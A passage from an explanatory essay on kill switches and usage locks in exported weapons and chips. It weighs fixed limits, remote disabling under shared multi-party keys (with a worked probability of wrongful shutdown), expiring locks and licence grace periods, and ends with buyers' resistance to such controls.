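An off switch might also give an enemy a way to disable the weapon. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, after China's internet regulator questioned it about alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. The company denied that its chips had any back doors and said that a kill switch would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

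### Shared control and locks that expire

A seller can avoid many of these problems by using a fixed limit that nobody can change remotely. The buyer can test it before paying and plan around it. A fixed limit suits conditions such as "only inside the tested area", provided that the seller discloses it. A secret change, like the one reported in HIMARS launchers, gives the buyer reason to wonder what else the seller changed. But a fixed limit is hard to correct if the fighting moves or the seller made a mistake, and it can't disable a stolen drone inside the permitted area.

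Remote disabling is more useful against theft and unauthorised re-export. The seller and buyer could share control of it, so that no single government could use it alone. For example, the seller, the buyer and a neutral body could each hold a key, and disabling a weapon could require any two. If each had a 10% chance of using its key wrongly, and they acted independently, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be:

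3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

That compares with 10% if the seller held the only key. In practice, the keyholders might not act independently, since a powerful seller could pressure the neutral body. Shared control also makes it harder to stop misuse by the buyer, because the seller would have to persuade the neutral body to act against the buyer.

A lock could also be temporary. The restriction could lapse after two years unless the seller gave a reason to renew it, or end once the buyer had tested the system in a new area and recorded the results. This would protect the buyer if the seller went out of business or lost interest. It would protect civilians less if the buyer just waited for the restriction to end.

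An expiring licence has the opposite effect, because the product stops working unless the seller renews the licence. A grace period can make this less dangerous. With 30 days, an army could keep fighting through a month without a connection, but a thief could also use a stolen drone for up to a month. The buyer could also have an emergency override that records its use in a sealed log.

Powerful buyers may reject even these compromises. The US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic partly because it feared interference, although Anthropic had no way to switch off the copies of Claude it had delivered. A smaller army may have to accept a lock to get the weapon, unless another supplier offers a similar weapon without one.
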